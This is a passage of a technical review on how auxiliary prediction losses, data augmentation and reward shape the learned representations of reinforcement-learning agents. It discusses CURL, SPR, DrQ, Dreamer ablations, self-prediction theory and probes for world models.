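UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and arenas, while A3C averaged 54%. UNREAL matched A3C's best performance in about a tenth as many steps. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880% of the human score, but the median was 250%, so a few games raised the average a lot. All these figures come from the best three runs among many with different settings.

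Jaderberg and colleagues found that each of the three tasks helped when added alone. Two of them, reward prediction and value replay, use only rewards and values as targets, so some of UNREAL's improvement came from making better use of the reward rather than from predicting the world.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a more obvious predictive task, reconstructing the input image. On three maze levels, this sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. A colour frame of 84 by 84 pixels holds about 169,000 raw bits, so reconstruction supplied far more feedback than reward did. Its lower final scores are therefore good evidence that the kind of feedback matters as well as the amount. They suspect that reconstruction put too much emphasis on irrelevant parts of the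 scene, since the rewarding objects were rarely in view.

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, used a contrastive task instead. The agent's input is a stack of a few successive frames, and CURL makes two random crops of each stack. The encoder turns one crop into a query $q$. A slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the other into a key $k_+$, and does the same for crops of the other stacks in the batch. The loss is low when the query matches its own key better than it matches any of the others:

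$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\log \frac{\exp(q^\top W k_+)}{\sum_i \exp(q^\top W k_i)}$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix and the sum runs over all the keys in the batch. Picking one key out of 512, the batch size in most of the experiments, takes 9 bits. In the counting world, the number of objects would provide at most 3.2 bits, so the encoder would also have to use features such as colour or arrangement, which are never needed to earn reward.

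CURL produced large gains on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, each scored out of 1,000. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC) learning from pixels. After 100,000 steps, SAC scored 179 on spinning an object with a finger and 42 on walking, whereas CURL scored 767 and 403. The gain was much smaller on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. CURL's median was 17.5% of the human score, compared with 16.1% for the same agent without the contrastive loss.

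A test by Srinivas and colleagues suggests that the content of the contrastive task mattered. When the loss could compare only single frames, which don't show motion, the agent did worse on most tasks, including those that need balance. But this version also encoded the frames separately, which could have contributed to the lower scores.

SPR, short for self-predictive representations, makes the agent predict its own future encodings. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the steps. The encoder turns the current observation into $z_t$. A small dynamics model takes $z_t$ and the next action and predicts the following encoding, then takes that prediction and the action after it, and so on for $K$ steps. A separate target encoder processes the observations that the agent really went on to see. After both have passed through further small layers,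 the loss rewards predictions $\hat{y}$ that point in the same direction as the targets $\tilde{y}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(\hat{y}_{t+k},\, \tilde{y}_{t+k}\big)$$

SPR never has to reproduce pixels or tell one image from another, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the positions in the counting world. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) reports the best results at the time on Atari with 100,000 steps. SPR still beat the previous best method when the researchers removed either the prediction of future steps or the image augmentation (random changes to the input images).

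These results are now mainly of historical interest. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) scored 983 on finger spinning and 970 on catching a ball in a cup after 500,000 steps, so these control tasks leave little room to show that a newer method is better.

### Cropping the images without the extra loss

CURL added a contrastive loss to SAC, but it also trained the policy and value estimates on randomly cropped images. RAD, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), by Laskin, Srinivas, Abbeel and three others, kept the augmentation and dropped the contrastive loss. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) describes CURL as SAC with the same kind of augmentation plus an auxiliary loss, so a fair test of the loss compares CURL with SAC plus cropping. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), by Kostrikov,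 Yarats and Fergus, presented a similar method, DrQ, which averages the value estimates over two altered copies of each image. DrQ beat CURL on the control suite without any auxiliary loss.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) tested this much more thoroughly in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* They added 19 self-supervised losses, one at a time, to a SAC agent that learned from cropped images. Some losses matched two crops of the same image. Others trained a head to estimate how far an image had been rotated, to reconstruct the image, or to predict some combination of the next image's encoding, the action and the reward. Without the added loss, each agent is just SAC with the same cropping, so comparing the two isolates the loss's effect.

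Each agent ran ten times on six control tasks for 100,000 steps. An agent's relative score is the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average agent on each task, summed over the six tasks.

| Agent | Auxiliary loss | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without cropping | None | −8.9 |
| Predict-Future | Predict the next image's encoding | −6.2 |
| SAC with cropping | None | 1.0 |
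| CURL | Match two crops, compared with other images | 1.1 |
| Predict-Reward | Predict the reward from the image and action | 3.8 |
| DINO | Match two crops, without other images | 4.0 |
| RAD | None | 5.3 |
| Best evolved combination | Weighted mixture of six losses | 5.5 |
| DrQ | None | 6.0 |

Eleven of the 19 losses failed to improve on SAC with cropping, and none of the 19 reached RAD or DrQ. Cropping alone accounts for about 99% of the gap between plain SAC and CURL on this scale. On finger spinning, SAC scored 239 without cropping and 725 with it, while CURL scored 718. CURL did better at catching the ball (730 against 541), but individual runs varied so much that differences of this size are weak evidence. The original comparison showed that CURL as a whole worked very well, but most of its improvement over plain SAC on these tasks came from cropping.

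Of the losses in the table, Predict-Future comes closest to teaching an agent how the world changes, but agents trained with it scored far lower than agents trained with no auxiliary loss. The loss may have caused the encoder to collapse, as can happen in a JEPA, so the result doesn't show that such knowledge is useless. Collapse would fit the agent's score of 0.7 on a running task, where SAC with cropping scored 172.

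The evolved combinations came from a search over the weights of six losses and the cropping strength. The first search trained 50 combinations in each of 15 generations, with five agents per combination, on one running task. A later search used all six tasks and found the mixture that scored 5.5. That mixture put nearly all its weight on inferring the action and the reward from two successive images. Even with this much tuning, the auxiliary losses scored only slightly higher than RAD and lower than DrQ.

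The results varied outside the control suite. On a real robot arm that had to reach for a cube, SAC with cropping beat CURL, an evolved combination of losses, and DrQ, while SAC without cropping failed to learn. But on seven Atari games, cropping made the agent worse. Reconstructing the image helped most there, and was the only auxiliary loss that clearly beat the agent without one. Li and colleagues conclude that no single loss or augmentation works best everywhere. Their claim that auxiliary losses add little to augmentation is well supported for the control suite but doesn't extend to Atari, where augmentation didn't help.

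Their result depends on more than reward. Training an agent on shifted copies of an image, with the same reward for each, builds in by hand the abstraction that small shifts don't matter. That would suit the counting world, where moving all the objects a little leaves the count unchanged, but randomly changing colours would remove information that a car needs to obey traffic lights. The amount of shifting also matters. When Li and colleagues cropped from images of 88 by 88 pixels instead of 100 by 100, SAC's score on the running task doubled, but its score on walking fell by more than half.

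SAC with and without cropping learned from the same reward function over the same number of steps. The reward must therefore have carried enough information for much better performance than plain SAC achieved, at least once cropping had taught the agent which changes to ignore. So plain SAC's failure on these tasks is poor evidence that scalar reward carries too little information.

### Searching for a better loss

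*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* reports a search over the losses themselves, whereas Li and colleagues searched only over mixtures of existing losses. Each candidate loss trains the agent to predict some of the states, actions and rewards in a short stretch of experience from others, which allows about $7.5 \times 10^{20}$ possible losses. The search trained agents with a population of 100 candidates, kept the best quarter, altered them and repeated the process, with a budget of 16,000 GPU hours for each of three tasks.

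The winning loss takes the encoding of one state and the next three actions, and predicts two rewards and the encodings of the two following states. It beat CURL on all six of the usual control tasks. On running, for example, it scored 449 after 100,000 steps, compared with 299 for CURL. It scored higher than DrQ on three of the tasks and lower on the other three, using the DrQ scores that Li and colleagues measured, though the two teams averaged their runs differently. It also beat CURL and DrQ on 26 Atari games, although the search for the loss had used only control tasks.

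The loss also helped agents that didn't use images. The researchers gave SAC the positions and speeds of a simulated humanoid's body, with no augmentation. After a million steps, plain SAC scored 7 on standing and 2 on walking. SAC with the loss found from images scored 286 and 299, and SAC with a loss found in a separate search on positions and speeds scored 329 and 311. Because these agents received no images, better vision can't explain the improvement. They may have benefited from learning how the body moves, or the extra loss may have made training more stable.

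The researchers also compared all the losses they had tried. In five of six settings, agents scored significantly higher with losses that predicted more states than they took as input than with losses that did the reverse. This favours the view that predicting the world is useful in itself. Predicting reward was associated with significantly lower scores in four settings and higher ones in only one, although Predict-Reward was among the best of Li and colleagues' single losses. These results are only correlations, because losses that shared one feature probably shared others.

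### Faster learning or a better end point

An auxiliary loss might only help an agent reach the same result sooner, and some of Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they doubled the training to 200,000 steps, SAC with cropping rose from 172 to 424 on the running task. Their best evolved combination of losses had reached 414 in 100,000 steps, so on that task the extra losses helped about as much as doubling the training. After 200,000 steps, CURL scored only 308 on running, though it did slightly better than SAC with cropping on walking.

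In the loss-search experiments, plain SAC's score from images fell from 128 to 99 on running and from 127 to 76 on walking between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, so slow learning alone doesn't explain its poor performance. UNREAL's higher final scores on Labyrinth also suggest that its advantage was more than faster early learning. We can't tell from either result what would happen with unlimited training, but an agent that stops improving after a fivefold increase in experience is unlikely to catch up soon.

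If reward is rare enough, learning faster and learning better are no longer distinct. An agent that happens to find a reward can start improving and collect more informative experience, while one that never finds any has no reward to learn from. A small early advantage can therefore determine whether the agent ever learns the task.

### Collapsing features

Another explanation for higher scores is that an auxiliary loss keeps the network in good condition. A unit is dormant if it produces almost no output whatever the input, so it can't help to distinguish situations. A network can also lose variety while all its units stay active, if they rise and fall together. Researchers measure this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. They calculate the singular values of the activations, which measure the strength of each direction,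 scale them to add up to 1, and take

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of direction $i$. Four equal shares give a rank of 4, whereas one share of 0.97 and three of 0.01 give about 1.2.

In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nasir, James and colleagues applied such measures to agents on 60 tasks with sparse reward. Their method, STRAT, adds a head that predicts a short description of the agent's situation. The description gives the agent's position, heading and carried items, the goal, the current subgoal, and the last action and whether it brought progress. The baseline was the same agent without the head, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update.

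The tasks take place on a 9-by-9 grid, of which the agent sees a 5-by-5 area. The agent receives neither the goal nor the rules by which objects turn into other objects. It gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds, and the reward is larger if it finishes quickly.

| Difficulty (15 tasks each) | What the agent must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reach or hold an object already on the grid | Both agents succeed |
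| Medium | Make an object, then reach or hold it | STRAT better on all 15 |
| Hard | Make an object, then put it beside another | STRAT better on 40%, both fail on the rest |
| Hardest | Line objects up to make another object first | Both fail |

STRAT kept a high effective rank and had no dormant units, while PPO's rank collapsed. This difference could be a cause of STRAT's better learning or a result of it. Nasir and colleagues point out that these measures of capacity also rise when an agent learns to complete its task. If PPO never finds a reward, it is trained to predict a value of zero for every situation. A network can output zero everywhere without any features, so the reward signal does nothing to preserve them.

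In one of their tests, the benefit of the extra loss depended on what the head predicted. When it predicted only the goal and subgoal, the agent still did badly on two medium tasks, with an average return of about 0.1 on one of them. Predicting the position and the last action worked well. A stricter test of whether any extra loss would be enough would use one that kept the features varied without providing any information about the world, but none of the reported variants did this.

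STRAT also doesn't test self-supervised prediction, because its labels come mostly from the simulator, which has access to the agent's exact position, the hidden goal and the steps needed to reach it. The policy never receives the labels as input, but they train the encoder on facts that the agent's observations may not reveal. The experiment shows that information missing from a sparse reward can make hard tasks learnable, but not that an agent could get the same benefit by predicting its own observations.

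### Removing each signal from Dreamer

The two signals are easier to compare in Dreamer, a model-based agent, because researchers can remove either one. Dreamer learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences imagined inside that model. The standard version, DreamerV3, trains the model to reconstruct images, predict rewards and predict whether the episode will continue. Further losses keep the model's predictions of its own internal states close to the states it computes after receiving the next image.

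*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced image reconstruction with a JEPA-style loss that predicts an encoding of the next image. The paper tested the agent in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, where unlocking new achievements raises the score more than repeating familiar ones.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with image reconstruction | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP, with encoding prediction | 16.2% |
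| Dreamer-CDP, reward prediction can't change the model | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP, without the losses that align internal states | 6.3% |
| Neither reconstruction nor encoding prediction | 3.2% |

The difference between the first two versions was not statistically significant, and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward (9.8 against 11.7), so the two are best treated as roughly equal. Earlier versions without reconstruction scored much lower, at 7.3% and 4.7%. An agent evidently doesn't need to reproduce pixels to do well in Crafter if it has another way to learn from what it observes.

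Removing encoding prediction lowered the agent's score by 13 points, while stopping reward prediction from shaping the model lowered it by 3.5. Most of the model's usefulness therefore came from predicting observations, as we would expect from LeCun's account, but reward also contributed something that predicting observations didn't.

This comparison doesn't carry over directly to model-free agents. Dreamer's policy trains inside the world model, so a model that predicts events badly gives it poor training data, even if the encoder has kept everything needed to choose good actions. A model-free agent trains in the real environment. The two encoders also learn from reward in different ways. Dreamer's world model learns to predict the current reward, which is nearly always zero in a sparse task. In an agent such as DQN, the encoder learns from bootstrapped value targets, which can differ between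 two situations long before either one leads to a reward. Hauri and Zenke's ablations don't test what an encoder could learn from those targets.

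## How the training signal changes what a representation contains

Agents can earn the same score with different encoders. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023), agents foraged in a small world seen from above, and they all learned the task when the network was large enough. The agent trained on reward alone tended to expand its representation around the rewarding states. An agent that also predicted what came next captured the layout of the whole world better. A third agent, whose extra loss only pushed different states apart, spaced them evenly regardless of the layout. Researchers can study how a loss produces such differences by changing the loss, keeping the network and data the same, and examining the encoder.

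### Four encoders in the counting world

Yu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in the counting world. Their encoder turns each image into 256 numbers. One small network predicts the next encoding from the current encoding and the action. Another, the auxiliary head, predicts some function of the image, such as the reward. They plotted the encodings of 256 images and used their separate decoder to check what information each encoder had kept.

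| Loss that trains the encoder | How the encodings group | What the decoder recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Three rough groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects | No shape, colour or position |
| Latent prediction only | One tight cluster | – |
| Reward and latent prediction | Nine clusters, one per count | No shape, colour or position |
| Latent prediction and a random function of the image | Spread out, but not by count | Positions, some shape and colour |

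Training on reward and latent prediction together gives nine clusters, even though the reward takes only two values. Yu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this. If the environment is deterministic and the network predicts every next encoding and every reward exactly, any two images that are not bisimilar must have different encodings.

Suppose an image of one object and an image of two had the same encoding. The predicted next encoding depends only on the current encoding and the action, so after "add" the images of two and three would also share an encoding. After another "add", the images of three and four would too. But the reward head would then have to output both 0 and 1 for that shared encoding, which is impossible. For every pair of different counts, some sequence of actions leads to the same contradiction.

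The theorem specifies which images the encoder must keep apart, but it doesn't require images with the same count to share an encoding. It therefore allows the compact clusters to spread into large blobs, as they did at times during training. Yu and colleagues made their plots when the clusters were most compact. They also used a very deep encoder of 69 layers to encourage the encodings of images with the same count to merge.

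The encoder lost position and colour for different reasons. Any trace of the unpredictable positions in the encoding would raise the prediction error. Keeping shape and colour would have added almost nothing to either loss, but neither loss required them, and the network's depth probably helped to remove them.

Adding prediction to reward therefore didn't give this encoder the abstractions of a video predictor, which would need to encode shape and colour. A network that predicts its own encoding, with only the reward to prevent collapse, needs to encode only the bisimulation classes. When the target was a random function that gives different outputs for almost any two images, the encoder also kept the positions, which are useless for reward. Clusters by count can also form without any reward. Kondapaneni and Perona, cited by Yu and colleagues, found them in a network trained in a similar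 world to infer which action had occurred between two images.

The reward-only result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because that encoder learned only to predict the immediate reward of images gathered by random actions. Yu and colleagues' network also had heads for action values and a policy, but they prevented those heads from training the encoder. Predicting exact action values would have required the encoder to distinguish all nine counts, so it may have formed only three rough groups because its target ignored the future, not because the reward carried too little information. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the reward-only network failed to converge at the usual learning rate and Yu and colleagues trained it at a much lower one.

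### What value learning picks up on the way

In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) worked out what bootstrapped value targets teach a learner about its environment. Their central point is that what the learner picks up depends on how its value estimates change during training, as well as on the final values.

A smaller version of the counting world shows how this works. It has four states: few red objects, many red, few blue and many blue. At each step, the colour changes with probability 0.05 and the count switches between few and many with probability 0.4. With the states in that order, the transition matrix is

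$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0.57 & 0.38 & 0.03 & 0.02\\ 0.38 & 0.57 & 0.02 & 0.03\\ 0.03 & 0.02 & 0.57 & 0.38\\ 0.02 & 0.03 & 0.38 & 0.57 \end{bmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of this matrix gives each state a score such that the expected score at the next step is the current score times a constant, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If red states score +1 and blue states −1, $\lambda$ is 0.9, because colour usually persists. If "few" states score +1 and "many" states −1, $\lambda$ is only 0.2.

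Lyle and Rowland treat value learning as a continuous process in which each estimate moves towards its bootstrapped target. If $V_t$ is the list of estimates at time $t$ and $V^\pi$ is the list of true values, then

$$V_t - V^\pi = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,(V_0 - V^\pi)$$

The error along an eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$, so errors along persistent features last longest. Suppose that the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step with many objects and 0 otherwise, and that $\gamma = 0.9$.

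| How the states are scored | $\lambda$ | Error left at $t=10$ | Size in the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 37% | 5 |
| By colour | 0.9 | 15% | 0 |
| By count | 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.61 |
| By colour and count combined | 0.18 | 0.02% | 0 |

The true values are about 5.6 for states with many objects and 4.4 for states with few, whatever their colour. But if the random starting estimates are higher for red states, they stay higher long after the learner has learned how the count affects value. Red states mostly lead to red states, so the learner corrects each red estimate using another that is too high by a similar amount.

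The learner would pick up this structure even if it received no reward. A Monte Carlo learner, which waits for the actual return instead of bootstrapping, would not pick it up, because all its errors shrink at the same rate, with about 0.005% of each left at $t=10$. Two learners with the same reward and the same final values can therefore hold different information about the world while they learn.

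The colour in these estimates is only a leftover error, and it fades if the policy stays the same. But while an agent is improving, its policy and values keep changing. In a small chain of states, Lyle and Rowland found that the persistent eigenvectors, combined with the current value function, represented the next policy's values better than another set of features did.

Networks don't necessarily behave this way, because they learn their features and output weights together. In Lyle and Rowland's equations, the features change in proportion to the output weights. If reward is rare, a network can predict values near zero by shrinking those weights, and its features then almost stop changing.

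An agent can avoid this problem by predicting values for many randomly generated rewards. With a very large number of predictions and fixed output weights, the features don't shrink to zero. In the four-state example, the features amplify each eigenvector by $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which is 5.3 for colour and 1.2 for count. The encoder would therefore represent colour more strongly than count, although only count affects the real reward. Lyle and Rowland tested random rewards on Atari and found that they helped in games with sparse reward, including Montezuma's Revenge. Echchahed and Castro describe a related method that improves the encoder by predicting random features of the observations, even when the main reward loss can't change the encoder.

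The assumption of fixed output weights is a serious limitation. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights change in a small four-room world, one feature at first resembled a smooth, persistent eigenvector. It later resembled the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which the fixed-weight theory doesn't predict.

### What self-prediction keeps

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar analysis of networks that predict their own next encoding. The encoder is linear and gives each state $k$ features, and a linear predictor maps the current features to the next ones.

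Such a network can collapse, but two precautions prevent this in their equations. First, a stop-gradient makes training treat the target encoding as fixed, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. Second, the predictor is kept optimal for the current encoder. With both in place, the features keep their lengths and the angles between them throughout training, so features that start out different can't become identical.

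Training never lowers a certain score if the transition matrix is symmetric, all states are equally common, and the features start out orthonormal. When the features are eigenvectors of the transition matrix, this score is the sum of their squared eigenvalues, $\lambda^2$. The highest-scoring encoder of a given size therefore keeps the eigenvectors with the largest $|\lambda|$.

The four-state matrix meets these conditions. An encoder with room for two features scores 1.81 if it keeps the constant and the colour, but 1.04 if it keeps the constant and the count. The best self-predictive encoder of that size would therefore drop the count, which is the only variable that affects the reward. A value learner's final estimates keep the count and drop the colour. With room for three features, the self-predictive encoder would keep both. Predicting several steps ahead favours colour even more, because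 each eigenvalue is raised to the power of the number of steps. At five steps, colour's eigenvalue is 0.59 and count's is 0.0003.

Self-prediction can also keep features that bootstrapping erases. In a two-state example from Tang and colleagues, each state leads to the other with probability 0.9. The feature that distinguishes the states changes sign at most steps, so its eigenvalue is −0.8. Self-prediction gives it a score of 0.64 because a reliable sign change is easy to predict. In bootstrapped value learning, errors along this feature disappear faster than in Monte Carlo learning.

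The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best encoder, and training can fail badly when transitions aren't symmetric. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 always leads to state 1. States 1 and 2 therefore have the same future, while states 2 and 3 have the same past. The encoder's output is both the input to the prediction and its target, and these uses favour different groupings. In simulations, the encoder hardly improved from its starting point. Using separate encoders for predicting forwards and backwards solved the problem.

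This theory also helps explain the complete collapse in Yu and colleagues' experiment, because their latent loss had no stop-gradient. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a stop-gradient in simulated robots with 50-dimensional encodings. Without it, the agents' returns dropped and the rank of the encodings fell from its starting value of 50. The rank stayed higher with a stop-gradient. In the counting world, a stop-gradient might have let latent prediction keep shape and colour, the most persistent features, so the single cluster shouldn't count against self-prediction in general.

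Ni and colleagues build on Li, Walsh and Littman's ladder. An encoder that can predict the reward and its own next encoding is on the bisimulation rung, and their ladder has a higher rung for encoders that can also predict the next observation. They also prove that an agent with exact action values and exact self-prediction doesn't need a separate loss for reward, because the expected reward is

$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big]$$

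where $z$ is the current encoding and $z'$ the next one. Adding self-prediction to a value learner, as SPR does, therefore requires the encoder to keep the bisimulation classes. An encoder has to predict observations before the theory requires it to keep things like colour.

To test the ladder, Ni and colleagues added 16 to 256 inputs of pure noise to the robots' observations. They used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for every agent, so differences in performance came from the encoder's training. As the noise increased, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted encodings. The agents trained on value alone did worst, even though their loss left them free to ignore the noise. In 20 grid-world tasks with clean observations and sparse reward, predicting observations worked best, and the encoder trained on value alone lost rank.

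*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same choice for linear networks. It explains why self-prediction helps alongside a value loss, whereas reconstructing observations can give more useful features when reconstruction is the only loss. In the four-state example, a small self-predictive encoder could lose the count, but adding a value loss would preserve the count.

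The benefit of self-prediction varies a great deal between tasks. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others, and conjectures that it helps the critic retain information when the reward isn't informative. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines self-prediction with prediction of the next observation. An extra layer separates the shared representation from the self-prediction target, so the self-prediction loss doesn't constrain that representation directly.

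### Reading other tasks from reward-trained features

In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) tested how well the features of reward-trained Atari agents work for other tasks. They first showed that most of what an agent learns is in its features. When they destroyed a trained agent's policy and value outputs but kept the rest of the network, the agent recovered far faster than it had originally learned.

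They then froze the trained agents' features from the layer just before the policy and value outputs, and trained new heads on them for self-supervised tasks. The table gives each head's performance as a percentage of that of a network trained end to end on the same task.

| Task | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the reward is positive, zero or negative | 99% | 63% | 67% | 29% | 25% | 44% |
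| Find the frame that is out of place | 91% | 33% | 43% | 38% | 42% | 117% |
| Infer the actions from the frames | 56% | 62% | 58% | 69% | 62% | 81% |

Some of these results are close to guessing. A network trained to find the out-of-place frame in Qbert succeeded 93% of the time on data from random play, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. If that network was similarly accurate on the trained agent's data, accuracy with the frozen features was only about 31%. Shelhamer and colleagues conclude that reward-trained features may be narrowly tuned to the task.

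The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the features also predicted reward poorly in several games, even though the agent was trained on reward. Features suited to estimating long-run values may be a poor basis for judging what happens in a few particular frames. Earlier layers may also contain information that the last layer has dropped. Shelhamer and colleagues give no results for an untrained network to compare with these figures.

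Transfer in the other direction was more successful. Shelhamer and colleagues pre-trained encoders on 100,000 steps of random play, then trained the whole network on reward. Combining the three tasks in the table made learning 2.7 times as efficient over the first 10 million updates and 1.3 times as efficient over 60 million. Final scores were 99% to 111% of those of agents without pre-training. Reconstructing the images with a variational autoencoder mostly did harm, cutting the final score to 51% in BeamRider and 62% in Breakout.

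In Breakout, transfer in one direction was a poor guide to transfer in the other. The reward-trained features were better for finding the out-of-place frame than those of a network trained for that task, yet pre-training on the same task reduced the final score to 37%. This may be partly because the pre-training used random play, which differs from what a skilled agent sees. In Pong, every auxiliary task worked better when the agent trained on it and on reward at the same time.

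A smaller experiment suggests that reward alone can form a usable code. *Disentangling representation and policy complexity in reinforcement learning* (2026) trained actor-critic agents in two grid worlds, with an encoder that assigned each observation a discrete code. The encoder learned functional codes even without a penalty on the information it used. But a code can be functional for one task and still omit everything that the task doesn't need.

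### Encoders that reward never trains

In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained the encoder without reward. Their loss, augmented temporal contrast (ATC), trains the encoder to match each frame with one from a few steps later rather than with other frames. Only the layers after the encoder learn from reward.

These agents matched or beat ordinary ones on all six simulated robot tasks and on five of eight Atari games. They did clearly worse on Breakout and Space Invaders. The largest benefit came in a laser-tag game where the agent often sees its opponents but seldom tags one. The agent that learned its features from reward stayed at an average score of zero, while the agent that used ATC's features improved. The predictive loss can train the features whenever the agent sees an opponent, whether or not it scores.

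Features learned with ATC also worked for new tasks. Stooke and colleagues trained one encoder on recordings from four robot environments and froze it. Agents using it in four other environments did at least as well as agents that learned their own features from reward. On Atari, an encoder trained on seven games usually did worse on the eighth than one trained on that game, but much better than a random encoder. The recordings came from partly trained reinforcement-learning agents, so reward still influenced which situations the encoders learned from.

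Reward training and contrastive training can lead to similar features. In a sample scene from Breakout, an encoder trained on reward and the best ATC encoder both responded most strongly near the ball, while a weaker ATC encoder responded mostly to the paddle. Encoders that did better on the contrastive task weren't reliably more useful for control, and randomly shifting the images often lowered contrastive accuracy while raising the agent's score.

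### Reusing features for new goals

In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wang, Miahi and colleagues asked whether features learned for one goal would help an agent reach others. They trained DQN agents to reach one location in a maze shown as a 15-by-15 image, then froze the features and trained a new value network for each of 173 goal locations. They tested 150 sets of features, using nine choices of auxiliary task (including none), several designs for the encoder's last layer, and five runs of each.

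In networks with ReLU, a standard activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, agents that reused features learned from reward alone did worse on average than agents that learned from scratch. The features did transfer when the networks also learned values for five other goals, which was the best auxiliary task for these networks. Reconstructing the image and predicting the immediate reward generally did not help. Reward prediction may add little because it repeats what value learning already teaches. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives this explanation for a similar result in teams of agents, where predicting motion helped more.

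Changing the activation function had a larger effect than any auxiliary task. Wang and colleagues also tried the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which spreads each of the encoder's 32 output numbers over 20 bins, giving 640 features that are mostly zero. FTA features transferred consistently, even when the agent learned only from reward. ReLU features did better on goals very similar to the original and much worse on dissimilar ones. Training only on the same reward can therefore produce a narrow or a general encoder, depending on the activation function.

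To see why, Wang and colleagues measured several properties of the features. One of them, diversity, is high when the encoder places states with similar values far apart. An encoder specialised for one value function would have low diversity, because it would tend to merge such states. Every FTA encoder had higher diversity than every ReLU encoder. The features that transferred best didn't have the most extreme level of any property, so more diversity wasn't always better.

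Transfer failed completely when the new value function had to be a linear function of the frozen features, regardless of which activation or auxiliary task the agents had used. A linear probe could therefore miss information that a small nonlinear network can use.

The maze can't show whether reward-trained encoders keep variables that don't affect the reward. Its image shows only the agent's location, which matters for every goal, so it has no irrelevant variable like object colour in the counting world. Wang and colleagues' Atari experiments are a somewhat broader test. They trained Rainbow, a more advanced relative of DQN, on the default versions of three games, then froze its features and used them in other versions of those games. In Freeway, for example, the default version has light traffic of slow cars, and other versions have heavier, faster traffic that includes trucks. The frozen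 features generally helped the agent learn the new versions faster than from scratch, while random features mostly prevented it from learning.

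## What has been found inside agents trained by reward alone

Rainbow's frozen features must contain something useful in several versions of a game, but faster learning doesn't show what it is. To find out what an agent represents, researchers search its activations for particular variables, such as a map of a building or a plan for moving boxes. They have found both in agents trained only on reward. They have also found agents that play well on many different levels without learning to aim for the object that earns the reward.

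### What counts as finding a world model

A probe can succeed even if the network has not computed the variable, because the input may already contain it in an obvious form or the probe may be powerful enough to compute it alone. Even if the network does compute the variable, it may never use it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that deals with these problems.

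Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room in some state $w$, and a camera $\alpha$ turns it into an image. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the image into internal activations, and the rest turns those into motor commands. A candidate world model might be the robot's position on a floor plan, which a simple function $\varphi$ could calculate from the room itself. The network contains this model if another simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, recovers the same position from the activations:

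$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

Approximate equality is enough in practice. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg then add three conditions:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function can recover it from the input. Researchers can also swap $f_1$ for a random function and check that the probe stops working.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function can recover it from the output.
- It is causal if its value helps to determine some aspect of what the network does. Researchers test this by changing the activations and watching the behaviour.

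Good behaviour alone doesn't meet this standard, since a lookup table could produce it. The definition covers only the state of the world, not how actions change it.

In the counting world, the count might fail two of these conditions. If all the objects were about equally large and bright against the dark background, the total brightness of an image would roughly give the count, so a linear probe could read it from the raw pixels. The count can also be read from a value learner's output, because each count has a different pair of action values. Finding the exact count would be more interesting in an agent that trains only a policy, because its output needs to show only whether to add or remove an object.

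### Maps in agents that can't see

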